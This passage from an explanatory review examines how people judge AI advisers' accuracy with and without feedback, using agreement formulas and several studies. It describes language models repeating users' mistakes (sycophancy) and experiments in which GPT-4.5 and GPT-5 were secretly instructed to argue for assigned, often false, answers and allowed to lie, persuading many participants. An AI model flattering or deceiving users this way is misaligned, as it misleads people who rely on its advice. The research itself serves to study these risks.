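The sceptical instruction made almost no difference to how often people accepted advice. The group that received it accepted 44% of wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and both accepted about 85% of right advice. On the more detailed d′ measure, the sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice and was not clearly better at resisting wrong advice. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the expected benefit. Participants received the instruction once, before they started, so the result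 does not rule out a larger effect from repeated warnings.

#### What happened to trust

Participants rated their trust and distrust from 1 to 7 after 48, 96, 144, 192 and 216 images. Trust had not clearly changed by the second rating, when they had seen only the first set of worse advice. The third rating, at the end of the worse advice, differed clearly from the first two. There was no clear change after that.

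Peters and Scharlau found one clear change but contradict themselves about its direction. They write in their results and conclusion that trust fell and distrust rose, but in their abstract that trust rose and distrust fell. The printed statistics match the abstract. The comparison weights the third rating +2 and each of the first two −1, so the positive coefficient for trust (0.17) means that trust rose. The researchers had predicted a fall, which would be easier to explain, but the statistics as printed do not support one.

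If trust did fall, people keeping count of the AI's errors could explain why it didn't recover. Someone who noticed every error would have seen the AI's overall accuracy fall from 90% at the first rating to 75% at the third, then rise only to 80% by the end. In any case, people with higher average trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. They tended to follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

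### A sudden drop in quality

Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time for the last 10. People's final answers were good moves 70% of the time in the ten problems before the change. This fell to 21% in the next five problems, close to the AI's accuracy, and rose to 33% in the last five. The answers people gave before seeing the advice showed no comparable change, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop. Of 48 players who had been doing reasonably well, only four got back to at least 90% of their earlier level.

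Someone who counted every answer equally would also have been slow to detect this change. If they started with no opinion and saw 16 right answers out of 20, then two out of ten, they would estimate the AI's accuracy at 19/32, or 59%, when it was really 20%. Someone who gave more weight to recent answers would notice the change sooner, but would also overreact to runs of bad luck when nothing had changed.

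Loss of self-confidence may also have slowed the recovery. Liu used data from Chong and colleagues. Gill and colleagues report that Chong's team found inaccurate advice lowered people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. A player who doubts both has less reason to go back to their own judgment.

### Whether errors on easy tasks cost more trust

The counting rule treats all errors alike, but an AI that fails at something simple may seem less competent than one that fails at something hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when its errors were on easy tasks.

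To test whether such errors also reduce use, the researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed and then saw the result. Afterwards they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the bidding rules, it was in participants' interest to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

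Participants bid less when they saw more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstrations, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents instead of 6. However, participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

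The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference to the bids, which averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones. But people rated AI as significantly less useful to them after easy errors, so their attitudes may have shifted without a matching change in behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy errors matter more to people with weaker expectations of AI.

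The errors in this experiment followed a simple pattern, and participants saw every one. In ordinary use, people are probably more likely to notice an error on an easy task, because they can check the answer themselves. An AI that fails mainly on hard tasks could therefore keep people's trust longer than one that fails just as often, but mainly on easy ones, even if people would judge both kinds of error equally harshly once they saw them.

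## How people judge an adviser when nobody tells them the right answer

Someone who never learns the right answers and cannot recognise the AI's errors can still compare its answers with their own. If the calorie AI keeps agreeing with a person who knows food well, it is probably quite accurate. This agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when the person is usually right and the two tend to make different mistakes.

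### What agreement can reveal

Suppose the question about each lunch has only two possible answers, such as whether it contains more than 600 calories. The person is right with probability q and the AI with probability a. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to be wrong about the lunches the person gets wrong than about the others. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The probability that they agree is therefore

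A = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

and a person who knows A and q can work out the AI's accuracy:

a = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

For example, someone who judges 80% of lunches correctly and agrees with the AI on 74% of all lunches can infer that the AI is right (0.74 + 0.8 − 1)/(1.6 − 1) = 90% of the time, without learning a true calorie count.

The formula doesn't work for a person who is only guessing (q = 0.5). A guesser agrees with any AI half the time, however accurate it is, and the formula divides by zero. When q is slightly above 0.5, the formula's estimate is very unstable. At q = 0.55, one extra percentage point of agreement raises the estimate of the AI's accuracy by ten points.

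The table shows how many questions a person needs to tell an AI that is right 90% of the time from one that flips a coin. It assumes a conventional statistical test, which mistakes a coin-flipper for something else 5% of the time and detects the 90% AI 80% of the time. The number of questions is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(A(1 − A))) / (A − 0.5)]²

where A is the rate of agreement with the 90% AI.

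| How often the person is right | Agreement with the 90% AI | Agreement with the coin-flipper | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 32 |
| 65% | 62% | 50% | 134 |
| 55% | 54% | 50% | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The top row is equivalent to being told the right answers. A person who is right 80% of the time needs about three times as many questions as in that row, which takes a month of lunches. A person who is right 55% of the time needs more than three years of lunches, so agreement is least useful to the people who most need advice.

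The person also has to know their own accuracy, q, and without feedback they may not. If someone is right 80% of the time and agrees with the AI 74% of the time, but believes they are right 90% of the time, they will estimate the AI's accuracy at 80% when it is actually 90%.

Someone who treats the rate of agreement as the AI's accuracy is in effect assuming that they are always right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that this underestimates any adviser unless the person really is always right, though this holds only for advisers who do better than chance. The 90% AI would seem to be 74% accurate. A person who is right more often than not also agrees with an independent adviser, on average, no more often than they are right themselves, so they could never discover from raw agreement that the AI was better than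 they were.

### Shared mistakes

People and AI systems often err on the same questions. Both may overlook the oil in a salad dressing, for instance. Let w be the share of questions on which both are wrong. Then both are right on a + q − 1 + w of the questions, and the rate of agreement is

A = a + q − 1 + 2w

Suppose the person judges 80 of 100 lunches correctly and the AI judges 70 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6 lunches, they agree on 62, and the earlier formula correctly gives 70% for the AI's accuracy. But if the AI repeats 15 of the person's 20 mistakes, they agree on 80 lunches, and the formula gives 100%. A better AI, with 90% accuracy and independent errors, would agree with this person on only 74 lunches, so it would look worse to someone judging by agreement.

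If the person doesn't know how many mistakes they share with the AI, their rate of agreement sets only loose limits on the AI's accuracy. When they disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. In the example, they agree 80% of the time and disagree about 20 lunches. The AI would be 100% accurate if it were right about all 20, and 60% accurate if the person were.

Seeing the advice before answering creates a similar problem. Suppose a person reads the AI's answer first, adopts it for half the lunches and judges the other half independently. They will agree with a coin-flipping AI on all of the first half and 50% of the second, or 75% overall. If they still treat all their answers as their own, the formula gives the coin-flipper an accuracy of (0.75 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6, or 92%. If they adopt every answer, they will agree with any AI 100% of the time and learn nothing about its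 accuracy. The judge-adviser experiment avoids this problem because people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas people who ask a chatbot first have no independent answer to compare with its advice.

### Counting disagreement against the adviser

The formula treats the person's own answer as one more fallible opinion, but people tend to give their own opinions more weight than advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, which measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and the way they revised it suggests that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

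People who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them could underrate a good one. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 lunches in 100, with the AI right on 18 of them and the person right on 8. If the person counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake, they will count 26 mistakes when the AI made 10, and 18 of those 26 will be their own errors.

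When answers are numbers, agreement is a matter of how close the advice is to a person's own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes two experiments by Yaniv in which people estimated the dates of historical events and then received advice that was near their estimate, far from it or in between. They gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. But people could do this on each question separately, without forming a lasting opinion of the adviser.

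### Agreement weighted by confidence

Pescetelli and Yeung studied whether people form opinions of an adviser when they get no feedback. They propose that people use their own confidence in place of the missing feedback, a strategy they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If the adviser disagrees with an answer the person is sure of, the adviser is probably wrong, so the person's trust should fall a lot. It should fall only a little if the person was nearly guessing.

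People can judge an AI's accuracy sooner if they count only the cases where they are confident in their own answers. Suppose half of someone's lunches are simple dishes, which they judge correctly 95% of the time, and half are stews, which they judge correctly 55% of the time. If they count every lunch equally, they need about 47 lunches to tell an AI that is right 90% of the time from one that is right half the time. If they count only the simple dishes, they need 13 of those, which takes about 26 lunches. But this works only if their confidence is justified and the AI is as good with stews as with simple dishes, since they can't detect that it is bad at stews by checking whether it agrees with them about simple dishes.

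In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes, flashed on a screen for 0.16 seconds, contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, each with a face and a recorded voice, and could revise their answer and their confidence in it. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other's stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others had no feedback on individual answers, but everyone saw their own overall accuracy after each block of trials.

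Participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and moved further towards their advice. They also favoured the advisers whose confidence was meaningful. The researchers found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, but this doesn't show that feedback made no difference. Each group had only 23 people, and in the group without feedback the effects on competence ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. The effects on how far people moved were clear in both groups, which is fairly impressive given that the agreement formula implies participants agreed with the better advisers only about 62% of the time, compared with about 54% for the worse ones.

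#### When agreement and accuracy come apart

The advisers' errors in that experiment were independent of the participants'. In a second experiment, with another 46 people, the researchers instead made each adviser's agreement depend on whether the participant's first answer was right, so that they could vary accuracy and agreement separately.

| Adviser | Agrees when the person is right | Agrees when the person is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
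|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, often disagrees | 79% | 17% | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate adviser who often agrees with a person shares that person's mistakes, so the adviser's agreement is a slight sign that the person is wrong. Even so, participants without feedback rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Participants with feedback rated advisers mainly by accuracy, but still rated agreeing advisers somewhat higher than their accuracy deserved.

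Participants' use of the advice differed slightly from what they said about it. Without feedback, how far they moved towards an adviser's answer depended mainly on how often the adviser had agreed with them, but accuracy seemed to have a small effect too. Confidence could explain the effect of accuracy, because accurate advisers agreed more often when participants were right, and people tend to feel surer when they are right. Participants also moved further towards advisers who had often agreed with them, even on questions where those advisers now disagreed. This shows that they had formed an opinion of each adviser and were not just discounting each piece of unwelcome advice.

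A third experiment, which Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) report in an earlier version of the paper, tested the role of confidence directly. The researchers gave 48 participants three advisers who were each right about 70% of the time and agreed with the participants equally often, differing only in when they agreed. When the participant was right, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if they were unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed 70% of the time in both cases.

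People trusted the bias-sharing adviser most without feedback and least with it. The anti-bias adviser was the most informative of the three, because support is more useful to someone who is unsure. The results fit the idea that people weight agreement by confidence, but the fit is imperfect. Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser's lead over the anti-bias adviser was not statistically reliable, and people rated the unbiased adviser lowest, whereas the idea predicts that the anti-bias adviser would be lowest.

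### Relying on a model of unknown accuracy

These advisers had human faces and voices. Lu and Yin asked whether people judge a machine-learning model the same way in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021). They used much the same speed-dating task as Yin and colleagues, and people could again change each prediction after seeing the model's.

In the first experiment, 301 people made 30 predictions and never learned whether they or the model had been right. The first 20 questions came from a pilot study, in which most people had given the same answer to each with high confidence. That majority answer was wrong on six of the 20. Each participant saw one of three models, whose predictions the researchers had set. All three models were right on 14 of the 20 questions, but they agreed with the majority on 8, 14 or 20. On the last ten questions, which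 people found hard, every model gave the same advice.

People followed a model's later advice more often if it had agreed with them more on the first 20 questions. The rate at which they switched to the model's answer was about half a standard deviation higher for the model with the highest agreement than for the one with the lowest. People also thought that models that agreed with them more were more accurate, competent and reliable. They relied more on these models both when the later advice was right and when it was wrong.

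The models were equally accurate but differed greatly in how useful they were. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, while the one that agreed least was right on all six. People relied least on the model that could have corrected them most. They felt sure of their answers to these questions but were often wrong.

#### What changed when people learned the model's accuracy

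The second experiment, with 466 people, used the same questions, but the models agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20. Participants were then told that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those questions, but not which ones. After that, people followed the model with 80% accuracy more than the one with 50%, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect on their reliance.

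When people learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had often disagreed with it followed it slightly more than those who had usually agreed, although this difference could have been chance. Lu and Yin suggest that the accuracy figure made people doubt themselves. That would be reasonable, because once people know the model's accuracy, how often they agreed with it is evidence about their own. Suppose the model was right on 16 of 20 questions. Someone who disagreed with it on ten can have been right on at most four of those ten, and therefore on at most 14 questions in total. Someone who disagreed with it on only four could have been right on all 20.

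People who had agreed more with the 80% model still called it more competent and reliable, but they didn't follow its advice more. They based their opinion of the model on different evidence than their decisions to follow it.

#### Which agreements and disagreements matter

In the third experiment, 402 people received no feedback, and the researchers varied whether the model's agreements and disagreements with them fell on questions they felt sure about. The researchers expected agreement on those questions to raise reliance on the model and disagreement to lower it, but neither happened consistently. Disagreement on those questions lowered reliance among people who had agreed with the model mostly on questions they were sure about, but made no clear difference among people who had agreed with it mainly on questions they were unsure about.

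People's views of their own ability may explain this. People who had agreed with the model mainly on questions they were unsure about tended to rate both its accuracy and their own lower. Those whose disagreements with it were on such questions tended to rate its accuracy higher and their own lower. The perceived gap between the model's accuracy and their own varied across the groups much as their reliance did. The result needs some caution because the groups actually agreed with the model at different rates. To make them comparable, the researchers analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on no more than eight of the 12 questions, and the people left in each group may have differed in other ways.

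### When agreement raises confidence but not reliance

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) examined agreement between people and an algorithm on questions the people found hard. The 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, and on those the researchers had the algorithm match the participant's first answer one, five or nine times. Only some participants learned the outcome of each case. Everyone then judged 15 more cases without feedback.

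How often the algorithm agreed with people had little effect on how much they relied on it. But when people received no feedback, more agreement made them more confident in their own predictions. Their confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale when the algorithm had matched their predictions five times instead of once, and perhaps another 0.17 points higher when it had matched them nine times. The researchers detected no such effect among people who learned the outcomes.

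People were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so by the agreement formula, a match with the algorithm gave almost no information about either of them. Participants were sensible not to rely on the algorithm more after a match, but they had no good reason to feel more confident. The weak effect on reliance fits the idea that people give little weight to agreement when they are unsure. However, participants had other evidence about the algorithm, because the researchers had told them that its probabilities were well calibrated. The researchers also excluded 369 of the original 862 participants for failing attention checks.

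An AI can affect people who never change an answer to follow its advice. If it agrees with what they already think, they may become more confident and see less reason to check.

### Agreement between two AIs

A person with two AIs can also compare them with each other. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with AI teammates drawn from a pool of 16. On the bonus questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Teams scored points for right answers, so they could learn about the AIs over time, but when deciding, they had to judge each answer without knowing whether it was right.

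Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed and one was correct. Agreement between the AIs was the most common reason for revising an answer, accounting for 55% of the revisions that the researchers coded from recordings.

Agreement also misled teams when the shared answer was wrong. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right gave up their own answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. These differences are more informative than the exact rates. Gor and colleagues also report that teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the lower switching rates unless the percentages have different denominators.

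Agreement between two answers is stronger evidence that they are right when the question is open than when it has two options, because wrong answers to an open question rarely match by chance. Suppose two AIs are each right 60% of the time and err independently. On two-option questions, both are right 36% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 16% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 36/52, or 69%, of the time. If their answers match one time in ten when both are wrong, as they might on open questions, an agreed answer is right 36/37.6, or 96%, of the time.

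But independence matters as much between two AIs as between a person and an AI. If the second AI is a copy of the first, the two always agree, and their shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The tournament's AIs ran on a small set of models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players knew the AIs only by nicknames, so a team could not tell whether two matching answers came from different models or the same one.

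### An AI that repeats the user's view

So far the AI has given its answer without knowing the person's. In conversation, people often reveal what they think, and language models tend to agree even when the person is wrong, which is known as sycophancy. Someone who asks "This looks like about 500 calories, doesn't it?" may get their own estimate back.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations between GPT-4o and 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with the AI and then gave a final ranking. On average, 2.2 of the items in a participant's first top six were not in the experts' top six. For each additional wrong item in a participant's top six, the AI's top six contained about 0.26 more wrong items. When the AI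 repeated a larger share of a person's mistakes, both its advice and the person's final ranking were worse.

This is partly true by definition, because advice with more wrong items is worse advice. The study also did not assign people's first rankings at random, so some scenarios may have been harder for both the person and the AI, making them err together even if neither influenced the other. Still, in this study people who started with poorer rankings, and so needed more help, received poorer advice.

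Koyuturk and colleagues note that the model may repeat a person's ideas because they are prominent in the conversation, rather than because it was trained to please. Either way, the model's agreement is weaker evidence that the person is right.

In a simple model, a person is 60% likely to be right about a two-option question and tells the AI their answer. The AI sometimes repeats that answer. Otherwise, it answers independently and is right 90% of the time.

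| How often the AI repeats the person's answer | How often they agree | Chance the person is right if the AI agrees | Chance the person is right if the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 58% | 93% | 14% |
| 50% of the time | 79% | 72% | 14% |
| 90% of the time | 96% | 62% | 14% |
| always | 100% | 60% | it never disagrees |

In this model, agreement from an independent AI raises the person's chance of being right from 60% to 93%. Agreement from an AI that repeats the person's answer 90% of the time raises it to only 62%, and agreement from one that always repeats it doesn't raise it at all. Disagreement from an AI that sometimes repeats the person's answer is as informative as disagreement from an independent one, because the AI disagrees only when it has answered independently. But an AI that repeats the answer 90% of the time disagrees on only 4% of questions, compared with 42%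 for an independent AI.

The person sees only the second column of the table. If they judge the AI by how often it agrees with them, as people did in Lu and Yin's first experiment, they will trust it more the more often it repeats their answers. Agreement is evidence of the AI's accuracy only if the person forms an answer before seeing the AI's and the AI answers without seeing theirs.

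## Experiments with the same AI adviser, with and without feedback

Even without feedback, people can use agreement as a clue to an adviser's accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They varied the adviser's accuracy and, in the first three experiments, whether people received ground-truth feedback.

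### Four conversations and a test

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many questions were counterintuitive. One asked which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). Participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

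Each participant then discussed five of these questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again after each conversation. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers gave it hidden instructions that assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it had an answer to defend.

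In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation tested whether this track record mattered. In it, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so the share of people it persuaded is the share who switched answers.

The researchers chose the first four questions so that participants could not judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. Each participant had confidently answered two of the questions right and two wrong. An adviser that is always right agrees with the two right answers and disagrees with the two wrong ones, while an adviser that is always wrong does the opposite. The half-right adviser also agreed twice and disagreed twice. Participants would not have been helped by giving more weight to questions they felt sure about, because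 they felt sure about all four.

Some people would change an unsure answer even without advice, so Jones and colleagues compared the adviser's success with an estimate of chance. If c is the participant's confidence in their first answer, expressed as a fraction, the estimated probability of switching by chance is

(1 − c) / 2

Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no idea switches half the time. This estimate is probably too high, because people tend to stick with an answer they have already given.

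### When people were unsure of their answer

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates learned the right answer after every conversation, while another 128 in Experiment 2 never did. The last question was one the participant felt very unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%, so chance was about 40%. The table shows how often the adviser won the last question.

| Adviser's record over the first four questions | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
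|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the always-right adviser was clearly more persuasive than the always-wrong one. The half-right adviser fell in between, but its differences from the other two were less certain. Without feedback, the adviser's accuracy had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. With 50 people in one group and 35 in the other, the difference between the always-right and always-wrong advisers in Experiment 2 has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so there could still be a small effect, but a gap like the 34 points in Experiment 1 would have been obvious.

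Even with feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people, reliably more than chance. Following it could still be reasonable. The optimist from the lunch example, who starts out expecting 90% accuracy, would still expect 9/14, or 64%, after four errors. Someone with 21% confidence in a two-option answer thinks it about 60% likely to be right. If the optimist were that confident in an answer and the adviser disagreed, the adviser would seem slightly more likely to be right (54%). The feedback had also shown participants that two of their own most confident answers were wrong, giving them reason to doubt themselves.

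The conversations made people much more confident without making them more accurate. In Experiment 1, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. The adviser was right on this question only about half the time, so following it could not have helped on average.

### When people were sure they were right

Experiments 1 and 2 were run at different times, so their participants may have differed in other ways. The adviser's success rate without feedback was also already so high that a good record could raise it only slightly. Experiment 3 addressed both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not, and to have an adviser that was right on either all or none of the first four questions. The last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most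 confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and its success rate by chance was only about 3%.

The researchers also varied the form of the advice. Some participants had conversations as before, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct without giving reasons.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Adviser won after four right answers | Adviser won after four wrong answers |
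|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | no | 19% | 16% |

In conversations without feedback, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, though the difference could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a 30-point advantage for the always-wrong adviser to a 10-point advantage for the always-right one. They are not consistent with the 46-point advantage that the always-right adviser had with feedback.

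Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations (17% against 42% overall), but a good record raised the odds of persuasion by a similar factor for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn how reliable the adviser's answers are, much as they might learn whether a gauge is accurate, and that the arguments have a separate persuasive effect. The record had a somewhat larger effect in conversations on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, so rapport may also contribute.

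Feedback can also make people more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake, even though it helps them resist a bad adviser. When an adviser that had always been right gave wrong advice, 67% of people who had received feedback abandoned a right answer, compared with 38% of those who had received none.

### Human and AI advisers

Experiment 4 compared AI advice with human advice. The researchers recruited 263 US adults online to make the decisions, and all of them received feedback. Some took advice from GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant, and both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. The decision-makers felt as sure about the last question as about the earlier ones (about 90%), but only half of them answered it correctly.

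Participants followed the AI's advice on the last question 90% of the time when all its earlier answers had been right, and 55% of the time when half had been. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did not know in advance whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who had talked to the AI identified it correctly afterwards.

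The human advisers may have gained little from a perfect record because they often didn't understand the answers they were defending. When arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One supported the right answer about the balloon by saying that helium makes it "defy gravity". Participants recognised that the always-right human advisers had seldom been wrong, but didn't rate them reliably higher for dependability than the half-right ones. Another possibility is that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, and so read more into a machine's record. Since everyone received feedback, the experiment can't show whether hidden errors affect human advisers differently from AI ones.

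### Whether reliance is gained or only lost

People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any record. After a perfect record it won 90%, which was not a reliable increase. In Experiment 2, an adviser whose accuracy nobody could check won about as often as the proven adviser in Experiment 1. The researchers conclude that people rely heavily on AI at first and less once they learn of errors.

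The evidence that people lose reliance is stronger than the evidence that they cannot gain it. An adviser that succeeds 83% of the time at the start can't improve much. The planned comparison also made a gain harder to see, because the AI argued for a true claim in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. In a fairer comparison, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%, although the result was borderline and weakened when the researchers used a broader baseline. The results of Experiment 3 (67% and 38%) also suggest that a confirmed record can raise reliance when people start out sure of their own answer.

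If errors stay hidden, people get no confirmation that the advice was right or wrong. In Experiment 2, the adviser's success did not change systematically from one conversation to the next, whatever its record. People who relied on it heavily at first continued to do so.

### Resisting a claim without distrusting the adviser

People without feedback still rejected some false advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser contradicted an answer they were sure of, participants accepted the always-right adviser's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong adviser's answer 53% of the time. Yet on the last question they followed both advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

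Another explanation is that participants saw too few errors to tell the advisers apart. Suppose they count an answer as the adviser's mistake only if they still reject it after the conversation. Each adviser disagreed with them twice, so on average they would count 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 mistakes by the always-right adviser and 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 by the always-wrong one. They would not count the always-wrong adviser's other two errors, because those matched what they already wrongly believed.

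Under the counting rule, the optimist without feedback would then expect the always-right adviser to be right 90% of the time in future and the always-wrong one 86%. With feedback, the same person would expect 93% and 64%. So without feedback, even someone who learned perfectly from the errors they noticed would have had little reason to treat the two advisers differently.

The pattern in Experiment 3 was less clear. Without feedback, the gap between the two advisers was undetectable in the first conversation but grew over the next three, which is consistent with people starting to tell them apart. But this did not carry over to the last question, where both advisers argued for a wrong answer.

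### Calling an adviser unreliable and following it anyway

Participants' ratings of the adviser reflected its accuracy somewhat better than their decisions did. At the end of Experiment 2, they rated how often it had been wrong, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). The average was 3.0 for the always-right adviser and 4.0 for each of the other two, although people had followed all three about equally often on the last question. In Experiment 1, people with the always-wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them had followed it on the last question.

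People may have known better and followed the advice anyway, but these are group averages, and those who followed the adviser may have rated it more highly than those who did not. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, so their opinion of the adviser may have come from remembering that they had rejected some of its claims. People were also nearly guessing on the last question in Experiment 1, so even an adviser they distrusted may have seemed their best option. When people in Experiment 3 had feedback and were sure of their answer, they followed the always-wrong adviser only 21% of the time.

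Ratings were also less informative in Experiment 3. Without feedback, people who had conversations with the always-wrong adviser found it less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but they did not report that it had been wrong more often.

### Honest error or intent to mislead

Feedback let people discover that an adviser was wrong, but not why. In Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the always-wrong adviser had made errors (an average of 5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer (5.9). The model could have answered correctly, and was wrong because of its instructions.

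Either explanation could account for four wrong answers. An adviser that guessed would get four two-option questions wrong only one time in 16, so four errors suggest a more systematic cause. But the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and an adviser with a few common misconceptions might have missed all four.

The cause of the errors affects how a person should respond. An adviser that makes honest mistakes will probably do better on easier questions, so a person can keep using it for those. An adviser working against the person may be accurate until a wrong answer suits its purpose. Jones and colleagues warn that people could mistake deliberate deception for honest error and be less cautious than they should.

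### When true claims had an advantage

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether its current claim was true. The AI won 81% of these when it argued for a true claim and 71% when it argued for a false one. This suggests that people can't reliably judge an adviser by how convincing it is, which makes feedback more important.

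This advantage was larger when people were more confident in their first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. It grew mainly because the AI's predicted chance of talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60% over that range, while its predicted chance of correcting a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

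The advantage of true claims over false ones also depended on conversation. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, among people without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when its claim was true and 48% when it was false. With one-line hints instead of conversation, the figures were 25% and 32%. People who can ask questions may be able to find the flaws in a false argument.

Across the four experiments, the AI gave up its assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in which it had a false claim to defend, but in only one of the 1,467 in which its claim was true. Nearly half of all concessions concerned a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. If the jar is full on day 10, it must be half full on day 9, but the AI had to argue for day 5. When the researchers excluded the conversations with concessions, the overall advantage of true claims narrowly missed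 statistical significance, though its link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in Experiment 4, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. It may also have followed its instructions more strictly, in which case the protection that concessions give users could weaken as models improve.

Human advisers in Experiment 4 found falsehoods harder to defend. They won the last question 65% of the time with a true claim and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. They did worst, at 26%, when arguing for a false claim that contradicted their own initial answer.

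The truth advantage least protects people who consult an AI because they don't know the answer. Across the experiments, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Participants who had studied more physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. But in the first three experiments, those who said they liked effortful thinking were better at resisting persuasion.

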